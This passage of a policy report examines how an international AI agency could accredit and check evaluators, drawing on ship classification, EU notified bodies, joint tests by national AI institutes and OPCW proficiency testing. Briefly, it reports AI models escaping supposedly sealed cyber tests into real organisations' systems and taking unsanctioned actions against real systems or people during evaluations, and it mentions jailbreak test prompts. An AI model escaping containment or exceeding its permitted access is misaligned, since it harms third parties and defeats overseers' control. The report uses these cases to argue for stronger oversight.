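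The EU tightened its rules after the *Erika* and created the European Maritime Safety Agency, which inspects classification societies. The European Commission can now fine a society or withdraw its recognition across the EU. Shipowners still pay for the surveys, but a society must not depend substantially on a single company for its revenue. When a ship changes society, the new one must get the ship's full history from the old one before issuing certificates. In 2013 the International Maritime Organization adopted a worldwide code for the organisations that flag states use to survey ships.

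An AI agency could copy the history rule almost word for word. A developer that changed evaluators would have to hand over everything the previous one had found, including drafts. The revenue rule would be harder to copy because there are so few AI developers. Brundage and colleagues report that in other industries, auditors' independence comes into question when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An evaluator that worked equally for five developers would get 20% from each. It would need seven equal clients to stay under 15% and ten to stay within 10%, and there are not ten frontier developers willing to pay for testing. Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher limit. The agency could avoid the problem by paying the evaluators itself.

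### Implants: notified bodies and PIP

In the EU, the maker of a high-risk medical device pays a notified body, usually a private company, to check the product and the factory's quality controls. The maker chooses the body from those that member states have designated.

TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified the quality controls of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received its implants. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never tested an implant or looked at the business records, which might have shown what silicone PIP was buying. France's medicines regulator uncovered the fraud in 2010 by inspecting the factory, after reports that the implants were rupturing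 unusually often.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but had to act on evidence that a device might not meet requirements. It left their liability to national law. Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland that year, but a Paris appeal court found the company negligent in 2021.

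EU rules now require surprise visits at least once every five years and tests of samples. Experts from the Commission and other member states help assess a notified body before its own government can designate it, which makes it harder for a lenient government to approve a weak one. Under the stricter rules, fewer notified bodies qualified, manufacturers queued for certificates, and in 2023 the EU had to postpone its deadlines. Strict accreditation would also reduce the supply of AI evaluators, which is much smaller to begin with.

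TÜV Rheinland saw what PIP prepared for it. An AI assessor that talks only to approved staff and tests only the model versions the developer supplies is in a similar position. An accredited evaluator should be able to choose which version to test and to return without notice. It could also open an ordinary customer account after release and check that the public model behaves like the one it tested, much as a regulator might buy an implant from a supplier. Safeguards will change some answers, so the evaluator would need to run the same comparison before release.

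| | Ships | Medical devices in the EU | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the standard | International conventions and the societies' own rules | EU law and technical standards | Nobody with authority; AEF-1 is voluntary |
| Accredits | Flag state; in the EU, also the Commission | Member state, after a joint assessment | Nobody |
| Tests | Classification society | Notified body | METR, Apollo Research and others |
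| Pays | Shipowner | Manufacturer | Developers and philanthropy |
| Can withdraw approval | Flag state or Commission | Member state | The developer, by ending access |
| Liable for a bad test | Depends on the court | Depends on national law | Untested |

### Should public bodies do the testing instead?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, mostly American, from aviation to accounting, to find a general rule for who should do such work. It scores each industry on "criticality", which combines how uncertain and severe the risks are, how sensitive the information is and how much it costs to verify a company's claims. Public bodies did more of the auditing where criticality was high and a few companies dominated the market. Where there were many products and the stakes were lower, as with radio devices, private auditors did most of it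 and the government only checked the auditors.

On this basis they divide AI testing by type. Public bodies, or experts they appoint, should take part directly in tests for critical risks when those tests need sensitive information or more access to a model than ordinary queries give. Private evaluators under public oversight could handle audits of company governance, most security audits and standard tests run through a developer's interface. In a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU, the public body might need hundreds of staff, with up to a dozen auditors on a single threat.

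The staffing figure is rough. Stein and colleagues scaled the staff numbers of other regulators to an American generative-AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. This gives 100 to 200 people based on medical device regulation and 600 to 900 based on aviation regulation. They concede that an industry's size does not necessarily match the number of audits it requires. An agency monitoring ten models would not need more inspectors because those models earned more money.

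A more serious weakness is that the study describes who audits but doesn't measure whether the audits work. It counts aviation as a case of heavy public involvement, but a public body can be formally in charge and still delegate the work to the company it regulates. Before two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, Boeing had come to certify 96% of the plane's parts itself, according to Brundage and colleagues. In an internal survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who were meant to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management.

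Brundage and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion about who should do most of the testing. They argue that governments can't match private salaries, keep specialists or adapt fast enough, and that using private auditors would prevent power over AI from concentrating in one institution. Many of these researchers work at organisations that could win the contracts, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in the answer. But the events of 2026 support their argument about speed, since few governments could have hired and cleared a team as quickly as the companies brought in private evaluators. METR's team was inside Anthropic 33 days after Amodei's pledge, and OpenAI signed its four assessors within about two months.

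Both papers call for public oversight of private auditors, and Robert Trager is an author of both. They disagree mainly about the most sensitive tests, and even there Stein and colleagues would allow private experts whom a public body appoints. An international agency should above all appoint the evaluator itself, because a private evaluator that the agency picked, briefed and paid would have much less reason to please the developer than one the developer had hired.

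### Breaking the payment link

The agency could charge every frontier developer a fee and pay evaluators from the pooled money. Brundage and colleagues list such levies and payment by insurers among several options, but don't choose between them because there is little evidence on which works best. A levy of only 0.15% on the $25 billion industry of 2024 would have raised $37.5 million, about what the agency's own laboratory would cost in its first year.

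An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers some of the best evidence. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the pool alone achieved. AI developers also have a power the factories lacked, because they can keep an evaluator from returning by switching off its access. METR already works without pay and could still lose access this way. If a levy funded evaluators, the treaty would also need to give them a right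 of access.

Random assignment would also be difficult with so few evaluators. If only two accredited organisations could test for biological risks, developers would know in advance who would test their models. The agency could still rotate the evaluators and have its own staff repeat a sample of their tests.

Accreditation should also cover containment. Tom's Guide reports that in 2026 Claude models escaped from supposedly sealed cyber tests into the systems of real organisations. Schwab and colleagues report that UK AISI recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions against real systems or people across ten evaluation runs. Developers and a well-funded government institute both made these mistakes, and small contractors are unlikely to do better without help. The accreditor should inspect the test network before a model goes into it, inspect it again without warning, and suspend any evaluator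 that hides an escape.

An evaluator will take the threat of suspension seriously only if the agency can manage without its work. The leading organisations have a few dozen people each, so suspending one could stop a whole category of tests just as several models were due for release, and the agency would be tempted to overlook the evaluator's faults. The agency would need at least two accredited evaluators for each risk, preferably from different countries, or enough staff of its own to take over a suspended evaluator's tests.

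## How well do national AI institutes already test together?

Of the four designs, governments have come closest to trying the federated network for AI. Between November 2024 and July 2025, a group of national institutes published the results of three joint tests. These were research exercises, mostly on models that anyone could download, but they show how the institutes divide the work and what goes wrong when several of them measure the same thing.

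### A network with no powers

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to connect their new AI safety institutes. In the network's founding document, the Seoul Statement, they aimed to speed up the science of AI safety and make the institutes' methods compatible. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists what members might do under the Statement: coordinate research, share tools and information, and exchange or jointly develop evaluations.

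The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul Statement but take part only through the EU. China is not a member. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, where the members signed a mission statement and the first joint test was on the agenda, according to *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024). It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name in late 2025, dropping the word "safety", according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026).

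The Seoul Statement is a declaration of intent, so members have no treaty obligation to take part. The network has no secretariat with powers of its own. Before the San Francisco meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) found no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions, and described the network as a gathering of entities, not an entity in itself. The network also has no right of access to models, so each institute depends on what its own government can require or its local developers will agree to.

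### The pilot: three institutes, one model

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint exercise in October and November 2024 to find out whether they could get the same results. They chose Llama-3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published, so nobody had to negotiate access. They gave it three public tests: school mathematics problems, reading-comprehension questions (some of them unanswerable) and a multilingual test in 14 languages. The institutes admitted that the first two were probably too easy for them to learn much about the model.

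At first, national institutes got different results when they ran the same test on the same model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that Singapore scored the model at 89.9% on the mathematics test, against 96.4% for the United States, even though both had put the same eight worked examples in the prompt. The institutes shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much it let the model write. After they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, and Britain's was 94.8%.

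The reading test produced a wider spread, and this time nobody had made a mistake. The model scored 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States. The Americans had spent extra time on their prompts and had the model reason step by step, while the other two gave it basic instructions. If a treaty had set a threshold at 80, the model would have crossed it only in the American test. An agency that pooled results from national institutes would therefore have to set the amount of elicitation in advance, or at least know how much each institute had done.

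The pilot took at most seven weeks, with weekly meetings. That is slow for running three existing tests on a downloadable model, though the institutes were still working out their methods during the pilot.

### February 2025: ten languages

In the pilot, the model did better in English than in any other language, and much better than in Yoruba or Swahili. The members concluded that they needed native speakers. For the second exercise, presented in Paris in February 2025, they translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2. Singapore and Japan led the multilingual testing, and Britain led a separate strand on cybersecurity.

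The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests, and Japan repeated the Japanese ones. Another AI model classified each answer as acceptable or not, and people who knew the language checked its classifications.

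*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were slightly weaker in most other languages than in English. Averaged across languages, human reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. An AI judge disagreed with the reviewers more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). It often wrongly accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

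Reviewers also used local knowledge to catch bad questions. One prompt tested whether the models would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian reviewers, who were judging the Cantonese answers under Canadian law, pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, which Singapore was unlikely to have known.

In the cyber strand, Britain ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, and on 13,000 prompts from an internal French test. The French test alone produced 130,000 samples, because the model attempted each prompt ten times. This time the institutes agreed on the prompts beforehand and used Inspect, a British testing framework. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits this with speeding up the review and avoiding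 the need to reconcile results afterwards.

The Paris meeting came 12 weeks after the one in San Francisco. The full multilingual report followed in June, four months after Paris.

### July 2025: agents

The third exercise tested agents, models that use tools and carry out a task in several steps. The network published it at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Nine members took part, without the United States. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the cyber strand. (Australia's industry department, in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, also lists Japan as a leader, but the exercise's own report gives Japan no strand to lead.)

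Singapore tested two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. These were the earlier ten without Cantonese and Malay, plus Hindi. In one task, an agent had to post tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contained a password. The agent passed if it left the password out or asked what to do. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the larger model passed 46% of its tasks on average and the smaller one 23%.

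These figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent also failed if it couldn't use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Some failures came from translation, for instance when a name was translated in the task but not in the tool that had to look it up. The institutes ran each task only once, so they sensibly treated small differences between languages as noise.

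Two AI models judged the agents' work, and they were less reliable than the single judge in February. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili across most types of task. The judges were usually too lenient. When one agent was told to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, both judges classified the request as harmless. For now, an agency that wanted to test agents in Kiswahili would need speakers of the language to read the transcripts.

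In the cyber strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on Cybench and on 79 easier challenges, with ten attempts at each. They split the settings among themselves and varied the prompts, tools, output randomness and token budget. Most of these changes made little difference, and the choice of challenge set mattered far more. Extra tokens stopped helping before the budget reached a million. One model ran out of tokens on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it was repeating itself without making progress.

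That result is out of date, since UK AISI's later tests with much larger budgets had the opposite outcome on cyber tasks. The finding about repeated attempts is more likely to last. For 57% of the easier challenges, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

The institutes learned from one exercise to the next. In July they used two AI judges instead of one and hid the judges' verdicts from the human reviewers, who might otherwise have followed them. But none of the reports mentions an unreleased model, and little depended on the results. In February the network did not disclose which scores belonged to the French model and which to the American one. An agency would have to name the model, and its members might then no longer agree.

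Adan and colleagues had found no fourth joint exercise by October 2026, 15 months after Vancouver, although the network has since published guidance on measurement. The models tested in its last joint exercise are several generations old.

### Who writes the test and who runs it

In their 2026 study, Adan and colleagues used the reports of all three exercises to record what each member had done. They distinguish design authority, meaning the power to decide what to test and how to score it, from infrastructure authority, meaning control over the computers, data, funding and model access that the test depends on.

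In the cyber evaluation described earlier, the designer decides which company network to simulate, how many attempts to allow and what counts as a break-in. Whoever controls the infrastructure decides whether the test runs, on which model, and whether it is repeated. Adan and colleagues also divide design authority into contributing tasks or data and setting the scoring rules, because different institutes can do each.

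The table gives their totals for the three exercises. A member "designed" an exercise if it led the exercise or contributed something new, such as tasks, measures or variations of the tests.

| Member | Ran models | Designed | Led | Exercises with a recorded role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Singapore (each) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Japan and the United States (each) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Australia | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
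| France | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| South Korea | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| EU AI Office | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Kenya | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In every exercise the leaders also ran the models. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs. In February, Kenyan staff reviewed and analysed the Kiswahili answers. By July they had a larger role and wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools for them. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Four members contributed substantially to the design of the July exercise without leading it, and only Kenya among them ran no models.

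Adan and colleagues caution that their evidence comes from published documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's. The pilot report names only its three leaders, so other members may have had roles that were not documented. The documents also cannot show whether a member chose its role. Canada, a rich country with plenty of AI researchers, may have agreed to specialise in Cantonese and Farsi, and Kenya may have made a similar choice.

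One of their inferences seems less well supported. They observe that in July the automated judges did worst in the languages of participants with the least control over the infrastructure. The Kiswahili results fit that pattern in July but not in February, when the judge did worst in Japanese, the language of a co-leader that ran its own tests, and disagreed with reviewers on no more than 5% of the Kiswahili answers. No Indian institute belongs to the network, so the Telugu and Hindi results are weak evidence of how it treats its members. A shortage of training data could explain most of the July result, though not the February result in Japanese.

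The division of labour itself is well documented, and it matters for a pooled system. If Kenyan staff suspected that Singapore's scoring had missed a type of phishing, they would have to ask Singapore to change the rules and run the test again. If they wanted to try their tasks on a model released this month, they would have to wait for another exercise. (They could repeat the February tests without permission, since the prompts are public and so are the models' weights. They would still need a suitable computer.)

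The agency would face the same dependence on a larger scale. Institutes have run an exercise's main tests seven times, counting each of the pilot's three leaders separately, and Singapore's and Britain's institutes accounted for six of those. The United States co-led the pilot, contributed only to the analysis in February and was absent in July. An agency that relied on the network as it stands would have ten members, of which perhaps three could run a test when a model arrived. If a new British government cut its institute's budget, or Singapore decided that testing Chinese models was bad for business, the agency could lose most of its capacity within a year.

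The equipment would not necessarily cost much. Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects, some of them very small. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, designed and ran its own speech recognition tests using about 20 hours of processor time, which a foundation paid for. Researchers at two South African universities built and ran a test of models in five languages with no outside funding. Adan and colleagues rated both projects highly independent. But none of the twelve projects had access to a model before its release, and a grant would not have secured that access.

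### Tiers, timetables and secrets

In 2024, Adan, Guest and Araujo, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggested giving the network a more formal structure with three tiers of membership. Countries with established institutes would be core members, which could vote, lead working groups and have full access to shared resources. In return, they would need strong cybersecurity. Countries just beginning work on AI safety would be associate members, which could join working groups but not vote. Companies, universities and international organisations could be observers.

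A small secretariat would have permanent seats, probably for Britain and the United States, and one to three rotating seats. Members would fund it jointly, and the same fund could help poorer members take part in working groups.

Membership tiers would let the network grow without sharing sensitive information with every new member, but they would also formalise the present division of labour. Kenya's institute was new in 2024 and might well have ended up without a vote. The proposed permanent seats look worse in hindsight, because the United States did not take part in the joint exercise eight months after the San Francisco meeting. Under the proposal, particular Chinese researchers or university centres could join as associates or observers. That might work for a network that develops methods, but an international agency would want to test Chinese models, and Beijing is unlikely to grant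 access to a body in which it cannot vote.

CSIS was more concerned with getting things done. Because cooperation takes staff time and sometimes money, CSIS recommended that the network set clear goals with deliverables and deadlines, decide how it would be led, and explain what it offered that the G7, the OECD and the UN did not. The network has held no joint exercises since July 2025, as one would expect of a group without such deadlines. CSIS also wanted the network to extend American leadership, since the resulting practices would mostly affect American companies, but that aim may make other members cautious.

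The institutes' hardest question is what information to share with each other. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) grades information by whether it is proprietary, whether it could help someone build more capable systems and whether a leak would threaten national security.

| Grade | What the British and American institutes should do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Share by default | Evaluation standards and software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons in running an institute |
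| "Gray Area" | Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, risk forecasts, test results once the model is on the market |
| "High Trust" | Withhold by default, perhaps share with close allies | Access to unreleased models, test results before release, model weights, cyber incidents at developers |

In the joint exercises, members have mostly shared software, standards and results for models already in use. An agency would most need results for models that have not yet been released. It would also need detailed methods, because the pilot's institutes found the cause of their disagreement only by reading each other's code and transcripts. They could share these easily because the test covered school mathematics, but sharing them for a classified biology test would be harder, even between allies.

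Thurnherr's grades reflect British and American interests at a time when both countries' institutes depended on developers' goodwill. She expects the grades to change if the institutes gain the power to compel developers to provide information. A treaty with a right of access would remove one reason for secrecy, since a developer could no longer withhold its next model to punish an institute for sharing information. The security objection would remain, and it would be strongest for the models the agency most needed to test.

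### Specialise or duplicate

CSIS argues that institutes can save time, staff and money by dividing the work and not repeating each other's research. The exercises support this up to a point, since nine institutes did not each need to build a platform and a scoring guide, and Singapore did not need to hire Farsi speakers when Canada had them. The 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy likewise warns that it might be wasteful for every country to create an institute, and mentions regional institutes as an alternative.

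The case against is partly about fairness. Adan and colleagues argue that a member which only supplies tasks and languages never gets to decide what counts as a danger in its own country. They want each participant to lead at least one family of tasks, including the scoring, and to have its own access to the models and compute. Meeting all these demands would be expensive and slow with ten members, let alone fifty. Some small countries would also rather provide a good translator than run a laboratory.

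Accuracy is a better reason to duplicate tests. Thurnherr warns that a network which avoids all repetition could end up with a research monoculture, in which everyone shares the same mistake. In the pilot, Singapore's first mathematics score, 89.9%, was more than six points too low, and the institutes noticed only because two others had run the same test. If they had specialised, with Singapore testing mathematics and Britain testing reading, that score would have been the network's official result. In February, a second institute ran the tests only in Mandarin and Japanese.

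It therefore makes sense for institutes to specialise in languages and subjects, as long as more than one can run each test. The extra capacity would mostly require people rather than compute. Three engineers at each of five smaller institutes would cost about $5.3 million a year at the American rate in the worked budget, and less in Nairobi. The $5.3 million is a seventh of the cost of the agency's own laboratory. Adding these engineers would roughly double the number of institutes able to take over from Singapore or Britain, if developers gave them access to the models.

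## How can an agency tell whether a national institute's results are sound?

An agency that relies on national institutes has to know which of them test competently, and it has to defend their results to governments that dislike the findings. The IAEA checks its network of laboratories with duplicate samples and reference standards. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning those weapons, has the most developed system of this kind. Its inspectors collect samples of soil, water or blood, and laboratories in member states analyse the ones that leave the site.

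### How a laboratory earns its place

Before a laboratory can receive these samples, it must be designated by the OPCW. This requires accreditation to an international quality standard and good grades in the OPCW's proficiency tests, in which laboratories analyse material whose contents the organiser knows. According to OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), a laboratory must have entered at least three of the last five tests, and its latest three grades must be three As, or two As and a B. To stay designated, it must normally enter at least one test every calendar year. In March 2026 there were 29 designated laboratories for environmental samples, in 24 countries. Blood and other biomedical samples need a separate designation.

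*OPCW Proficiency Test* (Konopski, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes how a test works, using one from 2000 as an example. A designated laboratory takes soil, water or an extract from a wipe, adds small amounts of chemicals related to chemical weapons, and sends the same set of samples to every participant. The material can be deliberately hard to analyse, and in 2000 the soil was full of fuel oil. Each set also includes blanks, samples of the same material with nothing added. Participants have 15 days to name the chemicals and must support each identification with at least two analytical techniques. Another designated laboratory then marks the reports, taking off a point for each missed chemical and failing any participant that names one that isn't there.

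In the OPCW's 58th test, which ended in March 2026, a South Korean laboratory prepared samples containing seven chemicals and a Spanish one marked the results. Of the 25 regular participants, 12 got an A, eight a B, three a C and two a D (OPCW, 2026). Seven of the eight with a B reported all seven chemicals but lost a mark for giving too little data on one of them. A Hungarian military laboratory named all seven correctly but scored zero because it hadn't proved any of its identifications. A laboratory that makes an error can't enter the next test unless it explains the cause and what it has done about it.

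Four of the OPCW's 29 designated laboratories were under temporary suspension in March 2026. The only four graded C or D since 2023 are in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, so these are presumably the suspended ones. A suspended laboratory gets no real samples, though it can do other work for the OPCW. Japan's last three grades were C, C and B, so under the three-test rule it would need an A in each of the next two tests, which would take about a year at two tests a year. An AI agency that copied the rule would need enough spare institutes to manage without one for that long.

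Laboratories from rival countries also mark each other's work in this system. In one round, a Chinese military laboratory marked the work of 22 laboratories, including Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, according to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*. Livermore has done the marking in other rounds. In the 58th test, the Chinese, Iranian, Russian, British and American laboratories all got As. Being marked by a rival is easier to accept when the organiser knows what went into the samples, because a participant can challenge an unfair mark by pointing to its data. Participants in the 58th test discussed the draft marks with OPCW staff and then had two weeks to comment.

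New tests take much longer to develop than to run. The OPCW began exercises on biological toxins in 2016, and ten years later its test for ricin was still a voluntary trial, according to OPCW (2026). An AI agency could not wait ten years for a test of a new capability.

### The OPCW's own laboratory

The OPCW's own laboratory mostly organises this work. It receives the samples, prepares controls, sends them all to the designated laboratories and runs the proficiency tests. Konopski and colleagues mention that in 2000 its staff also analysed the test samples, to the same deadline as the participants, to understand where the participants might go wrong. The senior chemist did not take part because he had watched the other laboratory prepare the samples.

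In 2023 this laboratory moved from a rented building into a new Centre for Chemistry and Technology near The Hague, which also has training facilities. Voluntary contributions covered the entire €33.5 million budget, which was about two-fifths of the ceiling for modernising Seibersdorf. According to OPCW's *Centre for Chemistry and Technology*, the European Union, Canada and the United States gave around 60% of the total. China gave $30,000 and Russia is not listed as a donor, though each has two designated laboratories. Construction took about 19 months, but the centre opened in May 2023, five and a half years after the first formal proposal to member states (OPCW, 2023).

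### Salisbury, 2018

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Britain identified it as a Novichok, a type developed in the Soviet Union, and blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Britain then asked the OPCW to check its analysis.

According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), its team took blood from the three patients after checking their identity documents, and collected its own samples from places that might still be contaminated. It also took portions of the samples that British authorities had already gathered, so that it could test the British analysis. Two designated laboratories analysed the biomedical samples and two others analysed the environmental ones. The laboratories found the same chemical as Britain had, at high purity. The OPCW published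 its summary on 12 April, 20 days after the team left. The summary left out the chemical's name, which was in a classified report for member states.

Two days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, named the Swiss laboratory at Spiez as one of the four and claimed to have its confidential results. He said it had found BZ, an incapacitating agent that NATO countries had once held, and the ingredient used to make it. He acknowledged that Spiez had also found A-234, a Novichok, but argued that the concentration was high enough to have killed the victims. TASS's *Russia asks OPCW why Swiss experts’ conclusions on Salisbury case omitted* (2018) reported that Russia had asked the OPCW why its report left out the BZ finding.

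OPCW Director-General Ahmet Üzümcü responded on 18 April, in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018), that the BZ ingredient was in a control sample the OPCW's own laboratory had prepared as a routine quality check. He said that two designated laboratories had found and reported it, as they should have, and that no laboratory had found any other chemical in the Salisbury samples. By his account, the control worked as intended, and somebody then presented the control result as evidence.

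Spiez could say little in its own defence. Its spokesman said that its contract with the OPCW prevented it from confirming or denying anything, according to Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018). In a Twitter message reproduced by StopFake, Spiez said that only the OPCW could comment on BZ, but that it had no doubt the British laboratory had identified Novichok. Later that year, an American indictment accused Russian military intelligence officers of targeting Spiez's computers.

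Üzümcü's explanation is convincing, since control samples are ordinary practice and Lavrov's own account included the Novichok. But member states had to take part of it on trust. Although they heard a detailed technical briefing, the OPCW does not give them the full laboratory reports, because these could identify the laboratories. The Russian foreign ministry was still sceptical the next day, according to *Russia Dismisses Chemical Watchdog's Spy Poisoning Probe as 'Strange'* (The Moscow Times, 2018).

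The laboratories could identify the chemical and, when a couple fell ill in nearby Amesbury that summer, confirm that the poison was the same one (OPCW 2018), but they could not determine who had used it. At the Security Council, some members thought the high purity pointed to a state laboratory, while others stressed that the OPCW had blamed nobody, according to a United Nations account of the meeting. In December 2025 a British public inquiry into the death of Dawn Sturgess, the woman poisoned in Amesbury, concluded that the Novichok came from Russia (Chemistry World, *Public inquiry into death of Dawn Sturgess from Novichok poisoning concludes*). Britain was a party to the dispute, and its inquiry used evidence that chemical analysis could not have supplied.

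An AI agency should expect the same sort of attack. Suppose it reports that an American model can break into a hospital network, and Washington replies that one of the institutes found nothing and the agency hid it. Keeping the institutes' names secret, as the OPCW does with its laboratories, would help very little. The Swiss foreign ministry had all but identified Spiez before Lavrov did, and there are far fewer AI institutes than chemical laboratories. The agency would do better to name the institutes and let them confirm what they reported. It could also give every member a cryptographic hash of its list of control tasks before testing starts. If somebody later mistook a control for a finding, the agency could publish the list, and anyone could use the hash to check that it was the original.

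### A reference model in place of spiked soil

The agency needs a model whose abilities it already knows to run a proficiency test for AI institutes. It could take an open-weight model, train it further on a few hacking skills and run it many times on each task. If the model completed a task in 30% of 1,000 attempts, the agency would know its success rate to within about three percentage points. The agency would then give the institutes the kind of access to the model that a developer would, and ask them what it can do.

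To check an institute, an agency could ask it to test an AI model on seven simulated networks. The model can break into five of them, some only with the right tools or after repeated attempts. The other two have no way in and serve as blanks. If the institute reports a break-in on a blank, either its test is faulty or the model cheated and nobody read the transcript. The OPCW would fail a laboratory for the equivalent mistake. An institute that reports the right five networks without logs to prove it should get the same mark as the Hungarian laboratory.

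The comparison with chemistry fails in one respect, because whoever spikes a soil sample knows everything they added, while the agency has only a lower bound on what its reference model can do. An institute with better prompts might find an ability that the agency missed. So the marker should never deduct points for a higher score without reading the transcripts, and the agency should update its own answers after each round.

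Laboratories know when they are taking a proficiency test and presumably put their best people on it, which is why control samples mixed into real cases are valuable. The agency could likewise mix control tasks into real evaluations, or present a reference model as an ordinary release from a small developer. Institutes might recognize the reference model, but they would at least have to take every small release seriously in case it was a test.

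The tests would have to be more frequent than the OPCW's, because the methods for getting a model to perform at its best change every few months. Four rounds a year for ten institutes, at $17,700 of compute each, would cost about $700,000. A team of eight to build the reference models and read the logs would add about $3.1 million at the rates in the worked budget, bringing the total to about a tenth of the cost of the agency's own laboratory. The agency could also pair new institutes with experienced ones to exchange staff, as the OPCW's twinning programme does for laboratories seeking designation (OPCW, *Designated Laboratories*).

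### Common software, attempts and logs

A chemist's result depends on a shared protocol for preparing and measuring the sample. The equivalent for AI testing is common test software, an agreed number of attempts and complete logs. The institutes have tried most of this in their joint exercises, but nobody graded the institutes, and no exercise used a model with known abilities.

| OPCW practice | AI equivalent | Used in the joint exercises of 2024–25? |
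|---|---|---|
| Several laboratories get the same sample | Several institutes test the same model version | Yes, with open-weight models |
| Shared protocol | Common software, prompts and attempts | Yes, from February 2025 |
| Data to support each identification | Full logs and transcripts | Shared between institutes, but not graded |
| Spiked samples and blanks | Reference model and networks with no way in | No |
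| Suspension after poor grades | Agency stops accepting the institute's results | No |

AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) outlines the International Network's first guidance on best practice, completed that year. The guidance covers how to define an evaluation's aim, choose a benchmark, make results comparable, improve elicitation step by step, and decide what to log. To make results comparable, evaluators should pay attention to the settings used to generate the model's answers and to the scoring rules, which together caused the gap in Singapore's mathematics score. The guidance complements a publication by NIST, the American standards body. The network wrote its guidance for outside evaluators and cannot make anyone follow it. Further guidance, with more on agents, is due.

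The Canadian institute has argued that evaluators should be as transparent as possible but may withhold dangerous material, such as biological test data. An agency could apply this by receiving every test log and publishing only those that are safe to release.

If every institute must use the same prompts and the same ten attempts, their scores will match but may all understate what the model can do. It would be better to test in two stages. Each institute would first do a short standard run, identical everywhere, to show whether its equipment and scoring work. Only the results of this run would need to agree across institutes. Each institute would then try to get the best performance it could from the model, with a minimum budget but no maximum, and the agency would take the highest result that survived a check of the transcripts.

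### When do two results conflict?

Even perfectly run tests can give different results, because a model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose one institute sees a model break into a network in 3 of 10 attempts, and another sees the same model succeed in 6 of 10. Chance alone could explain the gap, but a minister reading both reports would probably assume that someone had made a mistake.

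Fisher's exact test is a standard way to check whether two institutes' results conflict. If both were measuring the same underlying ability, the nine successes in 20 attempts would split 5–4 between them by chance about 63% of the time, and 6–3 or more unevenly the other 37%. So p is about 0.37, far above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the results do not conflict.

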